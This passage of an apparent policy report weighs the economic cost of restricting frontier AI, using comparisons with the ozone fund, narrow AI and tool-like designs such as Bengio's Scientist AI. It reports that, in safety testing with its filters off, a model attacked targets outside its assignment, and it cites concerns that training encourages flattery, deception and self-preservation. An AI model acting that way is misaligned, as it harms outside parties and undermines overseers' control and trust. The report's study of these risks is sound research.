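Total cost alone cannot explain the difference. The Multilateral Fund has approved more money than Ecuador asked for, and about as much as North Korea's reactors would have cost. But the fund spread its costs over 35 years and 144 countries, and until 2023 its budgets never exceeded $200 million a year. The other two schemes were each for one country, and a single failure could end either of them.

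| Payment | What the payers had to measure | Source of the money | What the payment replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilateral Fund | Past use of chemicals, price of equipment | Contributions set by a formula, renewed every three years | The service CFCs provided |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Value of a nuclear weapon | Each supplier's own decision | Energy, but not security |
| Agreed Framework | Output of unfinished reactors | Yearly votes in Congress, allied governments | Energy, but not security |
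| Yasuní | Whether Ecuador would drill | Voluntary gifts | Half the lost income |

Having a substitute seems to have mattered most, because it made the other conditions easier to meet. The payers were funding machines, so they could check invoices, and the machines cost far less than the income at stake. Once a factory had converted, it had little reason to go back. Pfluger warns that other treaties may have no such technology to transfer. The Agreed Framework did offer North Korea a substitute, in the form of new reactors to supply the electricity it said it needed. But if its leaders mainly wanted a weapon to deter an American attack, reactors could not replace it.

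A permanent fund helps only if governments pay into it. The UN-run trust fund for Yasuní stayed almost empty. The ozone fund gets its money from countries that have accepted a duty to contribute, but even they may be growing less willing to pay. *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's technical panel (TEAP), estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–29, mostly to cut HFCs. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Only $360 million of that is new money, the least for any three-year period since 1994. The rest is left over from earlier years, so slow spending may explain part of the gap, but developing countries still have to meet the same limits on HFCs.

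## What restricting frontier AI would cost the economy

The Multilateral Fund could decide what to pay a refrigerator factory because new equipment has a price, but giving up better AI has no price to look up. Estimates of the cost of a one-year delay range from less than 0.1% to about 10% of world output a year. Part of the confusion comes from people using four figures interchangeably: what AI companies earn, what they invest, what users gain beyond what they pay, and how much growth future models might bring.

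### Revenue, investment and users' gains

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, up from $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). These annual figures come from its IPO prospectus, and US rules require an auditor to check them. Its unaudited revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.96 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

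Figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rest on unnamed sources. One person told Bloomberg that its revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal target. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Anthropic also counts sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian site iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Even without correcting for this difference, the two companies' combined revenue is only about a third of one per cent of American output.

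Investment is far larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance and finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Most of this is for AI. Bank of America thinks the big cloud companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

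Investment in AI is part of what AI costs, though it is sometimes cited as a benefit that a restriction would destroy. In the earlier worked example, it is part of the $10 billion that the technology costs to provide, not the $100 billion that it is worth. If a restriction cancels a data centre, its builders and electricians can eventually work on something else. The lasting loss is whatever the data centre would have been worth beyond its cost.

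Revenue understates the benefit, because many people would pay more than they do. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the difference by offering Americans money to give up generative AI for a month. The average user wanted about $98. Across 82 million users and 12 months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, when AI companies earned roughly $7 billion from the same market. The estimate predates most of the growth in AI use, so the gain is probably larger now. But it measures the loss of all generative AI, whereas a restriction on frontier AI would leave existing models in use.

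The growth that later models might bring is the hardest of these figures to estimate. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus values the world's knowledge work at over $40 trillion a year. That is the size of the market Anthropic hopes to serve, and it is little guide to how much more the world would produce with AI.

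### Growth forecasts from 0.07 points to more than 10

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that companies would profitably hand to AI within the decade (4.6 per cent) by the average saving on that work (14.4 per cent).

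| Forecast | Added growth per year (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.07 to 1.24, median 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023), United States | about 1.5 |
| GATE (Epoch AI, 2025) | more than 10 in many runs |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's method to other published estimates of the same quantities, and their median result was ten times his. Most of the disagreement at the low end is therefore about how much work AI can do and how much it saves. Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent relied on studies of models from 2023 or earlier, and it now looks low because today's models can complete much longer tasks.

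In GATE, a model of the whole economy built by the research group Epoch AI, companies invest in computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a growing share of all tasks. The extra output pays for more computing power, which automates more tasks. Acemoglu's method leaves out this feedback loop because it fixes in advance the share of tasks that AI does.

The high growth forecasts depend on AI eventually doing nearly all tasks. Suppose AI did half of all work for free, people did the other half at their old speed, and neither half was useful without the other. Output could at most double. If that took 20 years, it would add about 3.5 points of growth a year, and then growth would slow again. If machines could do everything, including building more machines, human tasks would no longer limit growth. Many economists doubt this will happen soon, since laboratory experiments, construction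 and legal approval take time however fast the thinking is. Epoch's researchers expect growth to speed up well before AI does everything.

No evidence yet settles how much restricting frontier AI would cost the economy. American economic growth sped up in the third quarter of 2026, but largely because of consumer spending and investment in AI infrastructure, so the increase is little evidence of whether AI has made other businesses more productive.

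### More output per worker, but not always more products

Workers who use AI often produce more intermediate output, such as code, without their company finishing more products. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. On teams that used AI heavily, developers completed 21 per cent more tasks and merged 98 per cent more changes into their companies' code. But colleagues took 91 per cent longer to review each change, and Faros found no measurable improvement for companies as a whole.

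Workers can also misjudge how much they gain from AI. In a 2025 experiment, the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, the results suggested that AI saved time, but many programmers would no longer accept tasks without it, which made the comparison unreliable.

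Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI affects and linked their answers to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their time, but their hours and pay did not change measurably.

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the company's yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in 12 months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Much of that rise came from demand for its models, so it is not a measure of how much AI helped its staff. Electricity took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners had to redesign the buildings first, and companies may likewise have to reorganise before they benefit fully from AI. If so, they could still gain a lot from existing models during a pause.

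### The cost of a one-year delay

The International Monetary Fund put world output at about $117 trillion in 2025. Suppose it grows by 3 per cent a year without new AI models and by 4 per cent with them. Output next year is then $121.7 trillion if the models arrive now and $120.5 trillion if they arrive a year late. After that both paths grow at 4 per cent, so the delay leaves output about 1 per cent lower in every later year.

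| Added growth | Loss in each later year, at today's output | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 points | $82 billion | $10 |
| 1 point | $1.17 trillion | $140 |
| 10 points | $11.7 trillion | $1,400 |

How long the loss lasts matters as much as its size. Acemoglu forecasts a boost to growth that lasts ten years. If it then ends, a world that started a year late catches up in the eleventh year, having lost about $820 billion in total, the same as going without the full benefit for one year. If AI raised the growth rate permanently, the delayed world would never catch up.

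These figures assume that a one-year restriction delays all of AI's added growth by one year, which is probably too pessimistic. Companies would keep learning to use existing models, and if half of the extra growth came from that, the loss would halve. Chip makers would keep improving their products during a pause, so developers could make up some of the lost time afterwards. But the loss could exceed these figures if investors lost confidence and were slow to return.

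Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. If the 1-point forecast is right, 20 years of losses at $1.17 trillion a year come to $23 trillion. At only $1 million each, far below the roughly $10 million that American regulators use, the lives of everyone now alive are worth about $8,200 trillion. The delay is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of human extinction by about 0.3 percentage points. With the 10-point forecast, it has to lower that chance by almost 3 points.

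### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People can run it for as long as they like, then stop for good and keep their gains.

If another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of death, it is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones takes the current ratio in the United States to be about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

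| How much each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Risk of extinction accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A fairly small change in this assumption changes the result from a gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction to a few cautious years. Studies of how people handle money and risk mostly support the lower rows rather than the first, though estimates vary a lot.

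People would accept a higher risk of extinction if AI also lengthened their lives, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra goods do. In the second row, life today is worth 6 units and life with unlimited wealth only 7, so people would accept at most a 14 per cent chance of extinction to get unlimited wealth. If AI also doubled how long they would live, that life would be worth 14 units, and they would accept a risk of up to 57 per cent. This calculation values distant years as much as present ones. Jones's fuller version gives distant years less weight, which lowers the acceptable risk but leaves it well above 14 per cent.

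Jones's model compares only running AI with stopping it. It does not include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which is the purpose of most proposals for a pause.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The average person has about 40 years left, but someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever could expect to live about 1,400 years. If superintelligence could bring that about, a 3 per cent chance of it would give people an expected 42 years, so building it would raise their life expectancy even if the chance of it killing them were almost 97 per cent.

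Waiting could still be better than hurrying if it lowers the risk. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, and those who die during a delay lose their chance of a longer life. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 points, and deaths that year offset about 0.6 points of the gain. Waiting stays worthwhile for about ten years, until the risk has fallen to 7 per cent. If research removed only a fiftieth of the risk each year, the first year would lower it by 0.4 points, and waiting would never be worthwhile.

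Bostrom's own models are more detailed and allow for discounting and differences in quality of life. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because researchers can learn most from a system that already exists. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

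One reply is that people care about future generations as well as those now alive. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that anyone who counts all future lives equally should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The 2026 paper deliberately leaves out future generations, so the two do not contradict each other. But many people want their great-grandchildren to exist even if they will never meet them, and for these people the acceptable delay lies somewhere between the two papers' answers.

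The comparison with surgery is also imperfect because a patient chooses for herself, whereas a few companies and governments would choose for everyone, and people's interests differ. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, so waiting a year helps him only if it lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points. For a 20-year-old, a cut of less than a tenth of a point is enough. The 1,400 years also depend on superintelligence stopping ageing. If ordinary medicine would have added decades anyway, there is less to gain from hurrying.

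### How far American growth depends on AI

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent. Bloomberg's economists estimated in September that AI investment accounted for about half of the past year's growth of roughly 2 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*.

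If AI investment stopped growing, that 1 point of growth would disappear, and if it fell, the loss would be larger. The four big companies' spending in 2026 equals about 2.3 per cent of American output, so halving it would remove more than 1 per cent of demand at once.

Restricting frontier AI would reduce American output by less than the fall in data centre spending, because some of that spending goes on imports. If a data centre costs $100 million and contains $60 million of imported chips, it adds only $40 million to output in the year it is built. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment reduced US growth by about 1.5 percentage points in the third quarter. The article gives total growth as 4.3 per cent, which conflicts with the government's first estimate, so its figures should be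 treated with caution.

AI investment also displaces other investment. The economist Dean Baker writes in *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* (The National Memo) that construction other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, amid widespread reports that companies cannot find builders. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a rate of 13.1 per cent. If AI investment slowed, some of those builders and chips would go to other projects, but that would take time, and a recession could come first.

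Share prices depend on AI even more. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 20 companies, most of them tied to AI, have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated in 2021 that people spend about 3 cents a year less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, if Americans lost $4 trillion in shares, they would spend about $130 billion a year less, or 0.4 per cent of output.

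A fall of that size has already happened without any restriction. Seven large technology companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the six weeks to 20 November 2026 (The Standard, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*, 2026). *S&P 500 falls 10% from record, entering correction as AI trade unravels* (Nazareth, 2026) lists doubts about spending, the prospect of tighter regulation and expected rises in interest rates as causes. Nvidia's chief executive had also resigned in a scandal, and voters had backed candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres. With so many causes, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to fear of regulation.

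Lower share prices may weaken resistance to a restriction, because investors who already expect less from AI have less to lose. But politicians are less likely to risk a new restriction when voters' pensions are shrinking.

### Money already committed

AI companies have signed contracts for computing power years in advance. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised more than $100 billion in its November share sale, so it could pay the amount due in the first year even if its revenue stopped growing. The commitments due after that equal about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

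Alphabet, Google's parent company, has committed more than $1 trillion, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網. The two totals partly overlap, since Anthropic buys computing power from Google, which buys equipment to supply it.

Commitments like these make a restriction cost a company more. Suppose a company expects 100 in revenue from new models and needs 60 of computing power to build and run them. Before it signs a contract for the computing power, a ban on the new models costs it 40 in lost profit. After it signs, the ban costs it 100, because it loses the revenue and still has to pay the 60. If it can earn 50 by using the computing power to run existing models, the loss falls to 50, still more than before it signed. This gives the company good reason to fight a rule it might have accepted a few years earlier.

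The losses would also fall on a small group of interlinked companies. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its listing price, and both sell it computing power. A restriction would cost them money as shareholders and suppliers, and would limit their own models. DuPont had much less at stake in CFCs when it began supporting limits on them.

Anthropic's founders control just over half of its votes, so outside shareholders cannot force it to speed up. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace development regardless of business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But that promise is untested, and suppliers and lenders expect payment however the founders vote.

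Governments could reduce this resistance by announcing a restriction early and applying it only to computing power that companies order after a set date. The American rules on leaded petrol similarly let owners of older cars keep using leaded fuel until they scrapped those cars. But AI companies could rush to sign contracts before the date, much as developing countries had reason to use more CFCs in the years used to set their baseline.

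## Narrow AI as a substitute

Many people who want governments to restrict general AI models argue that developers could build narrow systems instead, each for one domain. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks they could probably train a narrow system to beat people at almost any well-defined task, though he notes in his essay Keep the Future Human that they would have to retrain it for each new one. His wider claim, that people can get almost everything they want without human-level general AI, also depends on limiting how far systems act on their own.

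If Aguirre is right, restricting frontier AI would give up little, but how well narrow AI can replace it varies greatly by use, as it did with substitutes for CFCs.

### Proposals that would let narrow AI continue

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases its limits mainly on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model.

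| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10²² operations in about a week. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using them, but developers could train them further with no more than 10²³ operations.

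These limits don't distinguish narrow systems from general ones. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so it would have been legal without permission. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴, just over the threshold for the ban. The draft lets a technical body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other activities it considers safe, though the United States and China could each veto them.

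*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Among other conditions, it requires developers to be able to say in advance what a system can and cannot do. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, compares this to calculating how many cars a bridge can bear (*Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Future of Life Institute podcast). AlphaFold meets this condition because it can only produce protein structures. Today's general models don't, since their developers may still be finding new abilities a year after release. Miotti thinks a general model could meet it too, for example if its developer proved that the training data contained no chemistry, but he says nobody has yet established the limits of what a general system can do.

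ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) also asks the US government to require a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft imposes a ban. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require companies that build products on a licensed model to declare each product's purpose and sector. This would stop a company from developing a dangerous general model and seeking approval only for one harmless use.

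Miotti expects the economy to change enormously under his plan, with machines doing most work even without superintelligence. Systems as specialised as AlphaFold could hardly do that, so he must be counting on fairly general models that stop short of superintelligence.

The best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, came on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The AI Safety Newsletter soon counted more than 50,000 signatories. The Statement does not mention narrow AI, but FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), suggests it as a substitute, saying that leading figures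 want "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy, education". In FLI's poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe, but this is weak evidence of how many would forgo a better chatbot.

### Where specialist systems still lead

Biologists need to know a protein's shape to understand what it does, and measuring one in a laboratory can take months. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the measurements. Google DeepMind has since published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and a later version predicts how proteins bind to drug molecules. General models can run such programs but haven't replaced them.

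Weather forecasting can also benefit from AI without frontier models. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produced the physics-based forecast, began running its own AI model daily in February 2025. These models still need physics models to reconstruct the past weather they learn from and to estimate the current conditions from which each forecast starts.

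Both tasks have decades of public data and a right answer that someone eventually measures. They also require little knowledge of other subjects, so a general model's breadth helps little.

### Where general models have overtaken them

In 2024 the strongest AI result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, came from two specialist Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. A year later, experimental general models from OpenAI and Google each solved five problems from the ordinary English text, within the contest's time limit. Google had given its model extra practice on proofs and some hints, so it was not purely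 general.

A specialised system from the start-up Harmonic also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, with proofs that a computer could check. But general models have gone well beyond school contests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best score on the tier's original version in July 2025 was about 5 per cent.

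OpenAI has compared specialised and general models at programming. It trained a version of its o1 model for programming contests and added hand-written strategies for choosing among answers. This system scored 213 out of 600 at the 2024 olympiad for school programmers. OpenAI's later general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems without those strategies. Everyday programming favours general models even more, because a programmer also has to work out what a customer wants and read other people's documentation. The Claude models that now write most of Anthropic's code are general models.

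Research assistance has also shifted from specialised to general models. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model generated plausible falsehoods. Researchers now use general models to search the literature, write code and analyse data. In July 2026, however, Kirgis and colleagues reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

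| Use | Specialist systems | General models | Could narrow AI replace future frontier models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein structure | Close to laboratory accuracy | Run the specialist program | Yes |
| Weather forecasting | Beat physics-based forecasts on most measures | Explain forecasts | Yes |
| Olympiad mathematics | Silver standard in 2024, gold in 2025 | Gold standard in 2025 | Partly |
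| Software | Mostly adapted from general models | Write most new code at some companies | Poorly |
| Research assistance | Few, and weaker | Useful under supervision | Poorly |
| Writing, advice, tutoring | Translation and little else | Used by hundreds of millions of people | Poorly |

### How much of the revenue narrow AI could cover

AI companies' accounts don't separate out revenue from tasks that narrow AI could do, so an estimate has to start from how people use the models. In 2025 economists at OpenAI and several universities classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages. Translation made up about 4.5 per cent, making images about 4 per cent and calculation about 3 per cent. Specialist programs could handle most of these uses, which total roughly 12 per cent. Programming accounted for another 4 per cent. Most of the rest was writing, advice, tutoring and looking things up. Protein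 structure and weather modelling were too rare to have their own categories.

Suppose narrow AI could cover the uses that brought in 12 per cent of OpenAI's $10 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and none of those that brought in Anthropic's $17 billion, which comes largely from businesses that use its models for programming and office work. Narrow AI could then cover uses worth $1.2 billion of the companies' combined $27 billion, or about 4 per cent.

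This figure is very rough because it applies consumers' messages from 2025 to revenue from 2026 and treats every message as equally valuable. The true share might be 2 per cent or 15 per cent, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than ten for narrow AI to cover half of the revenue.

Revenue also understates what narrow AI is worth, since people get AlphaFold's predictions and most weather forecasts for free. Under MIRI's draft, people would lose only future improvements to the models behind the other 96 per cent of revenue.

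*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are mostly not asking for those improvements, and that medical AI that avoids "dangerous generality" could provide things they do want, such as new medicines. It adds that anyone who fears slower progress could speed it up elsewhere, for instance by allowing more nuclear power plants.

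Sales suggest that customers want better general models. Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 was almost four times its revenue for all of 2025, even though its customers could have stayed with older, cheaper models. Some of that growth probably came from businesses discovering what AI could already do, and they could keep doing that under a restriction.

### Objections to narrow AI

Some specialist systems depend on frontier models. To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind used a version of its general Gemini model to translate about a million mathematics problems into formal language. Developers also train specialists by distillation, in which a large model answers many questions and a smaller one learns to imitate the answers. If frontier models stopped improving, specialists that learn from them would improve more slowly. This dependence matters most for mathematics and programming,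 where general models already lead. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast did not rely on chatbots, and developers could still distill existing general models.

Distillation also makes it harder for a regulator to know what a supposedly narrow system can do, because the smaller model may learn more than its intended task. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by requiring approval for any training run above 10²² operations, however the developer describes the product.

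A narrow system can also be dangerous in its own domain. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed a setting that normally steered their software away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. A world that relied on narrow AI would still need controls on such software and on the materials for chemical and biological weapons.

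MIRI replies that humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI tools, but might not survive a superintelligence that people could not control. On that view, narrow AI is a harmful substitute worth accepting, as HFCs were when they replaced CFCs. The reply is less convincing for narrow systems that write software, since AI companies could use them to build better general models. To prevent this, MIRI's draft restricts research on AI methods, and ControlAI's plan would not let AI systems improve other AI systems.

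ControlAI's rule shows how hard it is to define the line. It would ban only the use of "found systems" to improve other found systems. These are systems that developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code themselves. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* pointed out that this category includes almost all useful AI, including ChatGPT. It also includes AlphaFold. AI companies already rely heavily on their models to improve others, so regulators would have to decide when help with programming becomes a major contribution to the next model.

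Limits on computing power are easier to measure but may miss their purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, discusses why legal rules go wrong in this way and includes compute thresholds among its examples. According to MIRI, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued for four years, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match one that had needed 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research, and it would let its technical body lower the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, while the United States and China considered the change. Lower limits would also catch more narrow systems, so more of them would need exceptions.

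### Releasing a general model with one capability withheld

OpenAI restricted only part of what GPT-6 Astra can do when it began releasing the model in September 2026. It had classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of risk for cyberattacks. The public version refuses advanced requests related to cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the full capability. Everyone else can still use the model for mathematics, programming and writing, so the forgone benefit is much smaller than if OpenAI had withheld the whole model. Security teams outside the group bear most of this loss, since they could have used the model to find weaknesses before attackers do.

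This resembles an essential-use exemption, because OpenAI withholds a dangerous function from most users and permits it for a few with a strong need. But OpenAI chooses those users itself instead of applying a test that governments agreed on. It also plans to widen access over time, while the ozone treaty's exemptions are meant to end.

Refusing an exemption for CFCs also means that nobody makes the gas for that use, whereas Astra has its full capability whoever is using it, and OpenAI relies on filters and refusals to block that capability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software they rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. MIRI's paper warns that once a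 model can cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive measures.

Developers could instead leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as Miotti suggests for chemistry. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this on small models by removing text about biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering did not reduce their performance on other subjects. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

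It would be harder to remove the skills needed for cyberattacks. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether someone means to repair it or exploit it, so removing that skill would make the model worse at programming, one of the main things businesses pay for. A filter costs the developer much less, but anyone who gets past it can use the model's full capability.

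## Tool-like AI as a substitute

Narrow AI could replace only a small part of what AI companies sell, because customers use one model for many kinds of work. Tool-like AI would keep that breadth but lack autonomy. It could have as much knowledge as a frontier model, but it would only answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

### Early proposals

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, proposed building tool-like AI instead of agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another. An agent would work out the best route in the same way but would then drive it. Karnofsky thought that a very capable AI in "tool mode" would be extremely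 useful and much safer than an agent. The institute's director disagreed but admitted that the institute had never clearly explained why.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, expected companies to deliver general ability through many separate services, each with a fixed task and limited time and resources. One might design a chip, another test the design, and others develop new services. Together they could do almost anything people wanted from a superintelligent agent, although no single service would pursue long-term goals.

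### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, leads the most detailed attempt to design a tool-like AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and could affect the world only through its answers.

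One part of the system, the world model, would generate theories that might explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. Each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The other part, the inference machine, would estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true, averaged over all the theories.

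Suppose two theories explain the data on a new drug equally well, but one implies a 2 per cent chance of liver damage and the other 40 per cent. A system that settled on the first theory would report 2 per cent, while the Scientist AI would average the two and report 21 per cent, giving doctors reason to run more tests.

Today's chatbots learn by imitating human writing and then by being rewarded for answers people like. Bengio and his co-authors fear that imitation passes on human goals such as self-preservation, and that rewards encourage flattery and deception. The Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true.

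In research, the Scientist AI would suggest the experiments that best distinguish between theories, and people would carry them out. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a positive result a 90 per cent chance while the other gives it 10 per cent. A positive result would then make the first theory nine times as likely as the second. If both theories predicted the same result, the experiment would not help researchers choose between them.

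The Scientist AI could also check other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action broke any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and it would block the action if that chance was too high. Third, it could help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

The authors acknowledge that researchers have tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, and that nobody has shown the methods work at the scale of frontier AI.

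### Aguirre's rule

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a rule for all developers instead of a particular design. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that nobody should build it until developers can guarantee that it is secure. Developers could still build systems that combine any two of the three.

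| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Frontier model working as a programming agent | High | High | High |

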